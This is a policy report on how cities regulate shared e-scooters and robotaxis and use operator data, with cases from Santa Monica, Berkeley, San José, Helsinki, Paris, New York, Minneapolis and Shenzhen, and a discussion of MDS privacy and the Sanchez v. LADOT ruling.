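Santa Monica's first pilot charged operators $1 per device per day for using the street, according to the City of Santa Monica's *City Council Approves Second Shared Mobility Pilot* (2020). By 2021 the city charged 20 cents per trip instead. The two fees are equal at five trips a day, but under the trip fee a company owed 28 cents a day in street fees for a scooter that made 1.4 trips a day and nothing for an idle one. The change helped companies through a bad year, but it weakened the incentive the daily fee had given them to remove scooters nobody was riding.

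A company that needs more trips per scooter will crowd its fleet into downtown. To prevent this, San José and Berkeley require a share of the fleet to be in neighborhoods that the regional transportation commission classes as equity priorities. San José doesn't count priority neighborhoods that are downtown, so a company can't meet the requirement there. The requirement still conflicts with the goal of more trips per scooter, since a scooter in a quiet neighborhood probably lowers the company's average. Berkeley lets a company expand its fleet only after three months in a row in which it exceeds one trip per device, keeps half its fleet in priority areas and resolves 90 percent of complaints on time.

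Parking is harder to control because the rider decides where to leave the scooter. Cities penalize the operator rather than the rider, which gives the operator a reason to police its customers. In Berkeley, an operator pays $50 for each complaint it fails to resolve on time, and $150 if the scooter blocks access for disabled people. It must also make riders submit a photo of the parked scooter at the end of each ride. Santa Monica's 2021 rules also required companies to take $1 off a ride that ended in a marked parking zone.

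Berkeley goes further with a lock-to rule, which requires every scooter to have a built-in lock that holds it upright against a bike rack or another suitable fixed object, so it can't easily fall across the sidewalk. The rule only works if there are enough racks, so the City of Berkeley's *Shared Electric Micromobility Permit Program (SEMPP)* (2026) waives it in marked parking zones, which operators must design, build and maintain at their own expense. The city will approve up to 100 zones a year, each normally for six to 12 scooters and with a six-foot clear path for pedestrians.

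Fines are a weaker tool for controlling fleet size. An operator that exceeds its cap in Berkeley pays $50 a day, however many extra scooters it has out. At Bird's 2018 prices of $1 plus 15 cents a minute, 17 rides of average length would cover the fine. The stronger deterrent is Berkeley's power to cut the operator's fleet, permanently if it chooses, without refunding the $71 annual fee for each scooter removed. The permit conditions describe the fleet cap as "a conditional privilege and not a vested right". The operator has seven days to contest a cut, or less if the city finds an immediate danger.

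### Speed limits in software

Operators can cap a scooter's speed remotely and set a different cap for each part of a city. Santa Monica published digital maps of its beach path, pier, parks and other restricted areas, which operators loaded into their systems. When a scooter's GPS placed it inside one of these areas, the software had to shut off the motor or slow the scooter to 1 mph. The city credited an earlier version of this technique, called geofencing, with largely eliminating conflicts along the beach path. San José and Berkeley both require scooters that can slow down further in areas the city picks.

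A software limit is the most reliable of these controls where the map is accurate, because it doesn't depend on the rider's good sense or a nearby police officer. It works worst on sidewalks, where pedestrians need it most, because GPS often can't distinguish a sidewalk from a road a few feet away. Santa Monica told operators to prevent sidewalk riding, but it only "preferred" scooters that could detect a sidewalk and shut themselves off.

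### One operator or several

Cities limit the number of operators partly because each one needs supervision. Berkeley also uses its limit to shape the industry. It reserves two of its three permits for companies that use their own employees instead of contractors to charge and move scooters, and the third for a company whose main device has a seat.

San José will license only one company, chosen by competition, which can renew its license each year for up to five years. A company with no rivals has more reason to invest in a city, but San José will have no scooter service if its operator leaves. Because of this risk, the rules require the operator to run at least 1,000 scooters. An operator that can't meet this minimum may temporarily run fewer, but must average at least 500 a week. The minimum is a change from 2018, when cities were trying to limit scooter numbers.

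### What happened to injuries and parking

Shared scooters appear to have made streets more dangerous. Across 93 cities in six European countries, reported accidents with injuries rose by about 8.2 percent after they arrived, according to Tilburg University's *Rise in traffic accidents since introduction of shared e-scooters*.

The best result for regulation comes from Helsinki. In September 2021 the city and the rental companies cut the top speed from 25 to 20 kilometers an hour (about 12 mph), lowered it to 15 on weeknights after midnight, and stopped rentals between midnight and 5 a.m. on Friday and Saturday nights. *Speed and Nighttime Usage Restrictions* (Pakarinen, Kobylin and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital records for January to August 2021 with the same months of 2022. Injuries fell from 528 to 318 although riders took more trips, so the rate dropped from 19 to 9 per 100,000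 rides. Outside the night hours, when the lower top speed was the only new restriction, the rate fell from 13 to 8.

Some of the drop in Helsinki's injury rate has other explanations. Rides got shorter, and measured per kilometer the rate fell by 40 percent instead of about half. The fleet also roughly tripled, new companies entered, and riders had another year of practice. The study had no control group, but Tampere, another Finnish city, offers a rough comparison because it slowed scooters only at night. *Association of Nighttime Speed Limits and Electric Scooter–Related Injuries* (Liukkonen and colleagues, 2023) found no drop in injuries there, with 18 per 100,000 trips before the limit and 17 in 2022. Atlanta banned night rentals, and *The Effect of Nighttime Rental Restrictions on E-Scooter Injuries* (Anderson, Rupp and colleagues, 2021) found no clear effect at one large hospital. The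 daytime speed limit therefore looks like the most promising part of Helsinki's package, though evidence from two Finnish cities isn't enough to confirm this.

A South Korean study suggests that lower speeds might help by reducing harsh acceleration and braking. Swing, the country's largest scooter operator, removed its fastest riding mode in 52 cities in December 2023. *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?* (Choi, Yoo and Lee, 2026) compared cities where riders had used that mode a lot with cities where they had used it less. In the average city, the share of trips with harsh acceleration fell by 6.2 percentage points and the share with harsh braking by 5.3. Riders who lost the fast mode didn't compensate by riding the slower ones more aggressively. But the study didn't measure injuries, and the scooters recorded their speed only about every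 ten seconds. A "harsh" event therefore meant a change of roughly 18 kilometers an hour between readings, and a slower scooter has less speed to gain or lose.

Stockholm capped its rental scooters at 12,000 in January 2022, after the number had passed 23,000. Liu, Rajevic and colleagues (2025), in *Alcohol and electric scooter injuries in an emergency department*, counted 211 scooter injuries at one hospital from April to September 2021 and 138 in the same months of 2022. Trips across the city fell from 8.9 million to 5.8 million. The hospital saw about 24 injuries per million trips in both years. The cap probably prevented injuries by reducing the number of rides, and each ride was as risky as before. A city that wants people to keep riding would do better to start by limiting speed.

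The evidence on parking is much weaker. Santa Monica says its enforcement and public education "dramatically reduced code violations" in the first pilot, but its announcement gives no before-and-after figures. The city also reported that 85 percent of riders knew the basic rules, but that doesn't show how many followed them. Berkeley's complaint target has a similar flaw, since it measures only how quickly an operator moves a reported scooter. To find out whether lock-to rules work, a city would have to count the scooters blocking sidewalks before and after adopting them.

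### The Paris ban

Paris was among the first big cities to embrace rental scooters, in 2018, and it tried strict rules before banning them. In 2020 it limited the number of operators, according to Cities Today's *How the e-scooter ban has changed mobility in Paris*. Complaints about parking and safety continued, and in April 2023 the city held a vote in which 89 percent of voters chose a ban, though turnout was only 7.5 percent. The ban took effect on September 1, 2023. DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023) reports that 15,000 scooters carried about 20 million trips in 2022, and that scooters or similar vehicles were involved in 459 accidents that year, three of them fatal.

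Many riders seem to have switched to rental bikes after Paris banned rental scooters. Dockless bike trips rose from about 750,000 in September 2022 to nearly 2 million a year later, according to Electrek's *After Paris banned electric scooters, something surprising happened in the city* (2023). That increase equals about three quarters of an average month's scooter trips in 2022. Some of it might have happened without the ban, since cycling was booming in Paris. We also can't tell from ride counts whether the city got safer, because people crash on bikes too. Melbourne banned rental scooters in 2024.

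### Why late rules still worked

San Francisco had no permit system for rental scooters when they arrived, but it could remove them from the streets. Once its permit law took effect, a company that left 500 scooters out would have owed $50,000 a day, had its scooters seized and lost its chance of a permit. Companies were better off withdrawing their scooters and applying for permits, which let the city decide who could return and on what terms. Paris removed a far larger fleet five years after scooters arrived there.

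Delay still made scooters harder to remove. San Francisco passed its law within about a month of the launch and shut out all three companies that had started without permission. Santa Monica took nine months to approve its pilot, and by then its mayor, Ted Winterer, said there was "no denying the popularity" of the devices. The city could have impounded every scooter, but only by taking them away from people who rode them to work.

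## What can a city decide about robotaxis?

San Francisco could impound scooters that operated without a permit, but it had no such power over the driverless taxis that came later. Robotaxis use ordinary roads under traffic laws that states mostly write, so many American cities cannot license them, cap their number or ban them. A city still has considerable say over where they charge, where they stop and whether they may enter the airport.

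### Federal cars, state drivers, city streets

American governments divided up car regulation long before self-driving cars existed. Federal regulators set vehicle safety standards, states license drivers, and cities manage the streets. Robotaxis make the federal and state roles overlap because the driver is part of the vehicle.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but it doesn't approve new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterward. It has mostly issued guidelines for driving software, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, a guide from the University of Oregon research center Urbanism Next.

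States have therefore decided whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel, and their rules differ widely. Arizona and Florida stop their cities from banning driverless cars, while California runs its own permit system. Urbanism Next points out that cities with no say in whether the cars operate can still use speed limits, traffic signals and curb rules to influence how they operate.

### California's two permits

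A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive itself. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers, because the state treats robotaxis as a kind of chartered car service.

The DMV issues its permits in three stages:

1. The company tests its cars with a trained employee in the driver's seat, ready to take over. It must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or an equivalent.
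2. The company tests with nobody in the driver's seat. It must keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the cars. It must also notify the local governments where it will test, but it doesn't need their consent.
3. The company deploys its cars to the public. Its application defines the conditions the cars can handle, such as types of road, speeds and weather, and the cars may not drive themselves outside those conditions.

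The Public Utilities Commission has its own permit stages, set by rules it adopted in 2020. In a pilot, a company can give free rides, first with a safety driver and then without one. To charge for driverless rides, the company needs the DMV's deployment permit and a plan for keeping passengers safe when no driver is there to help them. The commissioners then vote on the application.

A city, like other interested parties, can file a protest before that vote. San Francisco did so in 2023, when Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and its rival Cruise applied to run paid service across the city at all hours. The city's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way, but the city had no vote on the applications. The commission approved both companies three to one that August, although Cruise lost its state permits within months.

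### What the city keeps

Robotaxis have to charge somewhere, and a city can regulate the land they charge on no matter who licensed the cars. Santa Monica has tested this power in court. In November 2024 Waymo began using two charging lots on Broadway, and neighbors complained of beeping, flashing lights and workers talking through the night. In court papers cited in *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026), one neighbor compared living near the lots to living "next door to a spaceship".

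The city council declared the lots a public nuisance in November 2025 and ordered Waymo to close them at night. Waymo kept them open and sued, and the city sued back a week later. On July 27, 2026, a judge barred the company from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He found that the city would probably win, and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could charge its cars during the day.

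An appeals court paused that order less than three weeks later, before hearing from the city (Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026)). In September, after reading the city's opposition, the court extended the pause until it decides Waymo's appeal. The nuisance case continues in the meantime. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes the order as overturned, but the ruling it quotes only suspends the order.

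Santa Monica's difficulty comes partly from its use of nuisance law, which requires a city to prove harm after it has begun. The depot's neighbors got less than three weeks of court-ordered quiet in almost two years. Zoning lets a city set hours, noise limits and distances from homes before a depot opens. To do that, Santa Monica would have had to foresee that a parking lot could become a robotaxi depot, which other cities can now do easily.

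Some cities have much more power over robotaxis at their airports, because they own the land and can act as a landlord. San Francisco's airport gave Waymo a three-stage permit in September 2025. Waymo had to test with a specialist behind the wheel and then carry employees before it could pick up paying passengers. The permit looks a lot like the ones cities write for sidewalk robots, and Waymo accepted it because airport trips are valuable.

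City control of streets and curbs works in a similar way on a smaller scale. San Francisco closed much of Market Street, its main downtown street, to private cars in 2020. In 2025 Mayor Daniel Lurie let Waymo's cars onto it, along with some of Uber's and Lyft's, with pickups at designated places. Waymo's state permits hadn't given it access to the closed street. A city can also move loading zones, ban stopping near a fire station or, if state law allows, charge for curb space.

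Agreements with fire and police departments cover what happens when a robotaxi encounters a fire hose or a police cordon. They typically include training, a staffed phone line, and a procedure for moving a stalled car. New York City makes such a plan part of its testing application (NYC DOT's *Application for Permit to Demonstrate or Test Autonomous Vehicles*). Where the state controls the permit, a fire chief has to rely on the company's goodwill or on another regulator. In July 2026, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to 710 WOR's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

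None of these powers lets a California city cap the size of a robotaxi fleet, though most cities started by capping fleets when they regulated scooters. A California city can make robotaxis quieter or keep them off a particular street, but it can't tell a company to run 500 cars instead of 1,000.

### How New York kept Waymo out

Cities have more influence where the state hasn't yet authorized driverless service. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that New York State law requires a human driver with a hand on the wheel at all times. To test driving software with a person at the wheel, a company needs a state permit and then a second one from the city's transportation department, NYC DOT.

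New York City wrote its rule in 2021 after a company started testing there. At the time, the state didn't consult the city on applications or tell it when a company could begin. NYC DOT's *Notice of Adoption* sets a $5,000 annual fee and requires at least $5 million of automobile insurance. Companies may drive only in areas and at times the city approves, and must first complete a supervised demonstration in each area. They must report a crash within four hours. If a company breaks a safety rule, the city can suspend its permit immediately, and testing must stop within 24 hours.

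The developer must also certify that its cars will drive more safely in New York than a human would. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the city judges the software, the test driver and the safety procedures together. A company could honestly certify a car with mediocre software if the test driver reliably caught its mistakes.

Waymo received the first permit in August 2025, for eight cars in Downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan south of 112th Street. Waymo submitted ten reports and met with city officials more than 20 times, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). The company reported no collisions, but this isn't strong evidence of safety. Waymo mentioned only thousands of autonomous miles, and American drivers average hundreds of thousands of miles between police-reported crashes.

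In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalizing pilots of driverless cars outside New York City. Other municipalities could have opted in, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee. She withdrew the plan a month later, after opposition from labor unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group that Uber backs (Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

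Waymo's state and city permits both expired on March 31. The Transport Workers Union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter* reported that the city had declined to renew, but Waymo said it was waiting for the state, according to The City's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). Either refusal would have been enough to end the testing. Even with both permits, Waymo couldn't have opened a driverless taxi service, because the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission must license for-hire cars and its rules don't allow driverless ones.

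Tesla then found a gap in this system. In the late summer of 2026, New Yorkers began to notice its Cybercabs, with a person in the driver's seat, and NYC DOT learned of them the same way. The department said they needed no permit because Tesla was testing a driver assistance system, which requires a person to pay attention at all times. Yet the city's rule defines autonomous technology as anything that can perform "part or all" of the driving task on a sustained basis, which seems to cover Tesla's system. The more likely loophole is that the rule requires a city permit only from companies that already have state approval, and Tesla hadn't applied for any.

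### Minneapolis votes for a human monitor

Minnesota had no specific rules on driverless cars when Waymo started testing in Minneapolis in late 2025. A state task force recommended allowing them under new regulations. In the spring of 2026, legislators of both parties agreed that the state needed a law but failed to pass one. It was unclear whether cities could act instead (MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026)).

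The Minneapolis council tried anyway, with an ordinance that would have required robotaxi companies to get a city license and keep a human monitor in the car. The monitor would have needed a driver's license and been paid at least the minimum wage. The ordinance would have taken effect in October 2027. Council member Robin Wonsley, one of its sponsors, said that date would leave time to adjust the rules (MPR News' *Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues* (2026)).

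The council passed the ordinance 7–6 on October 1, 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. His office had called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take away the city's power. On October 15 seven members voted to override him, two short of the nine they needed, and the sponsors said they would try again (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)).

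Frey's description seems fair. The monitor would cost a robotaxi company what it saves on drivers, much as San Francisco's escort rule did for delivery robot companies. The requirement would be easier to defend if it were temporary and ended once a company reached a set number of miles or a low enough crash rate.

The safety case for a permanent monitor is also weak, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone.

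St. Paul, across the river, chose to study the question first. On October 14 its council told the planning commission to consult disability advocates, rideshare drivers and others, and suggest rules on safety, data and worker protections. Council president Rebecca Noecker said the city had "breathing room" because no company was about to launch there (MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026)). A study costs little and doesn't provoke the legislature, but it will matter only if St. Paul finishes before the state acts.

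Boston's debate has run longer. The city let nuTonomy test cars with safety drivers from January 2017, at first only in a waterfront industrial park, and allowed it into harder conditions as it accumulated miles. When Waymo came to map the city in 2025, councilors proposed an ordinance that would have required a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle and a study of the effects before any driverless service. The Teamsters union wanted the human operator, while some disability advocates wanted the driverless cars. By then the city was considering who would lose work as well as whether the cars were ready, which had been its main concern in 2017.

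### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

The best crash data come from Waymo, which provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). The company told the news site The City that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places.

Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They counted Waymo's crashes per million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and used police records to estimate the rate for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. They gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most and adjusted for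 crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the estimate for human drivers, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These differences are too large for ordinary errors in the comparison to explain. If the researchers had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, an 85 percent reduction would still be 70 percent. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and serious crashes were so rare that the exact percentage is uncertain. Deaths are even harder to compare. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so 170 million miles of average driving would produce about two, too few for a reliable comparison.

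Average drivers may also be the wrong comparison for a city deciding whether to replace taxi drivers, who tend to crash less per mile. A Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner and prominent skeptic of robotaxis, compared Waymo with New York's for-hire vehicles. In July 2026 the team reported that Waymo was less safe, then retracted the study after Waymo pointed out flaws. The revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death (Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). But Waymo has never run driverless cars in New York, so the study compares its record in other cities with that of for-hire vehicles in New York.

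A low average can also hide a failure that every car shares. Waymo has acknowledged that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses loading children in Austin, and NHTSA is investigating a crash in which one struck a child near a California school, as Jefferson reports. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a software fault can repeat across a whole fleet until the company fixes it. A city can find such patterns before they show up in a national average, because its schools and fire crews see the failures happen.

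There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on the kinds of streets where they have driven most. That evidence doesn't show that cars from Tesla or a new operator are safe. This is a reason to license each operator on its own record instead of banning or authorizing all of them.

### Jobs, access and traffic

Drivers' jobs may divide these cities more than safety does. New York licenses about 180,000 taxi and for-hire drivers. Minnesota has about 12,000 rideshare drivers, 61 percent of them immigrants, who together earn an estimated $209 million a year. The Minnesota figures come from a study by the union-backed group North Star Policy Action, as summarized in Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), a podcast on Minneapolis politics. Those earnings average about $17,400 per driver, so many probably drive part time.

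Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance argued that drivers spend their pay locally, while robotaxi fares would go to Silicon Valley. This argument has some merit, but it omits the riders. If robotaxis make rides cheaper, riders can also spend what they save locally. The argument is much stronger if fares don't fall.

Linea Palmisano, a council member who voted against the ordinance, said she didn't see it as "local government's place to safeguard a job". A city that does want to help drivers could tax robotaxi rides, where state law allows, instead of requiring monitors, and use the money to retrain or compensate drivers who lose work. This would avoid paying somebody to sit in a car that may not need them, though a future council could spend the money on something else.

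Disabled residents have reasons both to support and to oppose robotaxis. Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told the Minneapolis council that human drivers refuse people with guide dogs far too often and that robotaxis could help. But the Jaguar cars that Waymo has mostly used have no ramp, so a passenger who can't leave a wheelchair needs a different vehicle, and there is no driver to help with a door or a bag. Urbanism Next suggests that cities write access requirements into permits, including low fares for poorer riders and booking by phone. California cities don't issue the permit, so they would have to ask the state for these terms or bargain for them at the airport.

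On congestion, researchers generally expect autonomous cars to increase total driving, because people will take more trips when travel is easier and the cars will drive empty between passengers. Shared rides and people giving up their own cars could offset this. The result depends heavily on price and fleet size. New York has capped the number of for-hire vehicles and limited how long they cruise without passengers. A city without authority over the fleet would have to rely on road pricing or curb fees, which often also need the state's approval.

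### A city that licenses the cars

In China, municipal governments hold many of the powers that American law gives to states. Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people, adopted a regulation on "intelligent connected vehicles" that took effect in August 2022. As a special economic zone, the city can make rules that depart from parts of national law.

Shenzhen's industry department can list car models that meet local technical standards, even if the national catalogue of approved vehicles doesn't include them. The traffic police register the cars. A fully autonomous car may drive with nobody in it, but only in areas and on roads that the police designate. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs approval from the city's transport authorities. Under the regulation, if a car with no driver is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victim. If a defect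 caused the crash, the owner or manager can then seek the money from the manufacturer.

| | California | New York City | Minneapolis | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can approve driving with nobody in the car? | State DMV | The state would have to change its law | Unsettled | City agencies |
| Who can approve paid driverless rides? | State utilities commission | City taxi commission, once state law allows | Unsettled | City transport authorities |
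| What does the city control now? | Depots, city-owned airports, curbs | Testing permits, taxi licenses, curbs | Depots, curbs | Vehicle listing, registration, roads, passenger service |

Shenzhen can therefore expand driverless service one district at a time and stop if something goes wrong, which San Francisco couldn't do in 2023. But Shenzhen also wants to be a center of the car and technology industries, so the same government promotes the companies and judges whether they are safe. Residents also have fewer ways to object than they do in Minneapolis, where a rule on Waymo had to go through a council, a mayor and a public hearing before it became final.

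## What data must operators share, and what have cities done with it?

A city that licenses scooters can usually look up every vehicle because its permits require operators to share data, whereas New York City found out about Tesla's Cybercabs only once they were on its streets. Many cities ask operators for data in a format called the Mobility Data Specification (MDS). Operators use it to send cities information about vehicles and trips, and cities use it to send back rules.

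The Los Angeles transportation department, LADOT, developed the Mobility Data Specification (MDS) for its scooter program, and a nonprofit, the Open Mobility Foundation, now maintains it. *Dockless Bike/Scooter Share Pilot Program Update* (2020), a report by Seleta Reynolds, then LADOT's general manager, put the number of cities using MDS at more than 90. *Technical Tutorial* (2026), from the European city network POLIS, puts it above 1,200. Bergen, Norway, began with scooters and is now extending MDS to taxis, shared cars and delivery robots.

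### How MDS works

For a scooter, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The scooter sends its GPS position and battery level to the company that owns it.
2. The company's software turns this into standard records. A vehicle record gives the scooter's ID number, type, location and status, such as available, in use or out of service. A trip record gives the start and end of a ride, with times and places. A separate list of GPS points, often called breadcrumbs, traces the route.
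3. The records reach the city over the internet. The operator can push them to the city as events happen, or the city can pull them from the operator when it wants them. Since *Release 2023-12-18* (2023), a major update to MDS, both methods have carried the same data.
4. The city's software, or a contractor's, checks the records against the permit. It can count the scooters on the street, for example, and compare the total with the fleet cap.
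5. The city publishes its own rules as a file, which the operator's software downloads and applies.

Suppose a city closes a street for a Saturday market. The file it publishes for operators would list the area's coordinates, the hours of the closure, the type of vehicle covered and a parking limit of zero. An operator's app could then prevent riders from ending a ride there, a use that LADOT (2018) described in an early briefing on MDS. The city does not have to contact each company separately. *Understanding MDS APIs*, a guide to the format, notes that cities can publish vehicle caps the same way.

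This works for rules that depend only on a place, a time and a number. San José also forbids parking a scooter where it impedes pedestrians, and someone usually has to look at the sidewalk to judge that. Even a rule about place can require more precision than the available technology has, as LADOT found when it tried to draw a no-parking zone around only the sidewalks of the Hollywood Walk of Fame. Some operators fitted sensors to detect tipped-over scooters, but LADOT found the readings unreliable and worried that operators could manipulate them, which is a risk with any data a company collects about itself.

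San José requires two data feeds from its scooter operator. One is public and helps people find a scooter to rent. The other is the MDS feed, which the city keeps confidential as far as the law allows, though it may publish summaries. The operator also sends a quarterly report with the location and severity of each collision, its response times to complaints, and its efforts to recover scooters from trees and bodies of water.

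### How a trip without a name can identify a rider

MDS records contain no names, phone numbers, payment details or rider IDs. But the Open Mobility Foundation's *Privacy Guide for Cities* (2020) tells cities to treat them as sensitive personal data, because someone could identify the rider by combining them with other information. The table below uses an invented trip to show how. The first column is roughly what a city receives, and the other two show the same trip in less detail.

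| | Full record | Rounded record | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Scooter 4417 | Removed | Removed |
| Start | Tuesday, 6:48 a.m., outside 212 Alder Street | Tuesday, 6 to 7 a.m., within about a block of Alder Street | Alder neighborhood |
| End | 7:06 a.m., outside an addiction clinic | 7 to 8 a.m., within about a block of the clinic | Downtown |
| Route | GPS points along the way | Removed | Removed |
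| Trips counted | 1 | 1 | 340 |

If only one adult lives at 212 Alder Street, a property record or an old phone book is enough to identify the rider. A neighbor who saw the rider leave could find out where the scooter went without knowing the address, by looking up the trip that started on Alder Street at 6:48. If the same trip to the clinic appears every Tuesday, there is little doubt that the rider is being treated there.

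Delaying the data by a day would stop someone from using it to intercept the rider, but the trip would be just as easy to identify afterward. The city could also no longer respond to problems as they happen, such as a dozen scooters blocking a bus stop.

Rounding coordinates to the nearest thousandth of a degree puts each end of a trip in a box about 365 feet by 300 feet in Los Angeles. The box could hold hundreds of people in a district of apartment towers, but perhaps only a few families on a street of large houses. With rounded coordinates, the city could no longer tell whether a scooter was inside a no-parking zone 50 feet wide.

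The monthly total protects riders best, particularly if the city also hides the totals for any pair of neighborhoods with only a few trips. It is still detailed enough to plan a bike lane, and it would support the rule by which Santa Monica set fleet sizes, since calculating trips per device per day takes only the number of trips and the number of devices. But if the operator calculates the totals itself, the city has to trust a company that can expand its fleet when its figures look good.

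The Open Mobility Foundation suggests a way to reduce this conflict. Enforcement generally needs detailed, recent data, while planning needs aggregated data from a longer period. A city can therefore check individual records for violations, save the totals, and delete the records soon afterward. The foundation warns that no method of anonymizing data is foolproof, so cities need legal limits on who may see the data and how it may be used.

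### Los Angeles against Uber

Los Angeles issued one-year scooter and bike permits in March 2019, and eight companies eventually received them. The city's transportation department (LADOT) required companies to report each ride's start and end points and times in real time, and its exact route within 24 hours. Uber, which then owned the rental company Jump, resisted, arguing that riders had "a reasonable expectation of privacy in the trip data" (Fortune, 2019). Several privacy organizations supported Uber.

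Los Angeles officials said they needed the data to catch companies that exceeded their fleet caps or allowed riding in forbidden areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber’s permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes* (2019). Marcel Porras, LADOT's chief sustainability officer, told LAist that the city no longer had to rely on what companies told it, because "we can see it".

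KTLA reported that Uber offered aggregated data in near real time instead. This would have protected riders better and could have been used for planning and for checking a fleet cap, but it wouldn't have let LADOT check a particular scooter in a particular place. Uber also had a commercial reason to fight, because LADOT was urging California regulators to adopt a similar system for Uber and Lyft cars, and both companies had closely guarded their car data for years.

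LADOT suspended Jump's permit in late October 2019. Uber appealed, and customers could still rent Jump's vehicles in February 2020, when a hearing officer, David Shapiro, upheld the suspension. Shapiro found that Uber had no evidence of anyone using MDS data to identify riders. He also faulted the city for not properly explaining how the data would solve problems, according to Smart Cities Dive. His criticism of the city seems more important than his finding about Uber, since a city should be able to explain why it wants sensitive data before collecting it.

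In March 2020 Uber told LADOT that it would comply, but about two weeks later sued the city in federal court (SmartCitiesWorld). Uber transferred Jump to Lime that May and dropped the suit in June. No court decided whether the city could demand the data over a company's objection.

### What the court decided in *Sanchez*

A scooter rider, Justin Sanchez, filed a separate lawsuit with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He argued that the city's data collection was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The ACLU of Northern California gave the example of data showing a ride from someone's home to a therapist's office or a marijuana dispensary.

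The district judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed the case in February 2021. She said she understood the concern about the "unprecedented breadth and scope" of the data collection but that it might be a question of public policy rather than constitutional law (Bicycle Retailer (2021)). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed her decision in May 2022 in *Sanchez v. LADOT*, in an opinion by Judge Andrew Hurwitz (2022).

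The city first argued that Sanchez couldn't sue, because nobody had identified him and perhaps nobody ever would. The court ruled that he could, because he claimed that the data collection itself violated his rights.

He lost on the next question, whether the collection was a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as checks given to a bank or numbers dialed through a phone company. The Supreme Court had made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where investigators obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company. It held that phone users don't really volunteer this information, because a phone produces it just by being on and modern life is hard without one.

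Hurwitz found scooters different on both counts. Sanchez chose to rent each scooter, knew that the company tracked rides to charge for them, and had to accept its privacy policy. Lyft said in its policy, which Sanchez attached to his complaint, that it would share location data with governments to comply with local laws. Scooters are also just one of many ways to make a short trip.

The court also considered how little the data showed compared with phone location records, which can track a person into homes and doctors' offices for months. A scooter record covers one ride, after which someone else rents the scooter. Sanchez argued that officials could easily identify him by combining the records with other data. The court replied, quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, that "an inference is not a search".

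This is the weakest part of the reasoning on privacy risk. Hurwitz pointed out that a regular rider might use a different scooter for each of three trips over a weekend, so nobody could track her by tracking one scooter. But if all three trips start or end at her house, someone could use that location to link them. The court didn't deny that officials could draw such inferences, but it held that the possibility of later inferences doesn't make collecting anonymous data unconstitutional.

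Some of the complaint's technical claims were also weaker than they sounded. It alleged that MDS located scooters to within 1.11 centimeters. That distance matches the seventh decimal place of a degree of latitude, so the figure probably reflects the number of digits in the format. Ordinary GPS is often off by several yards. The complaint also cited research in which two random points were enough to identify half the people in a location dataset. Such studies usually rely on a code that links all of one person's points, and MDS has no such code for riders.

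The ruling left open whether the city's data requirement violates California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits how government agencies obtain data from electronic devices. Sanchez had also sued under that law, but the court held only that he had no right to bring the claim and noted that the state attorney general could. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022), a law firm's analysis, points out that police may still need a warrant to make a company reveal one customer's past locations.

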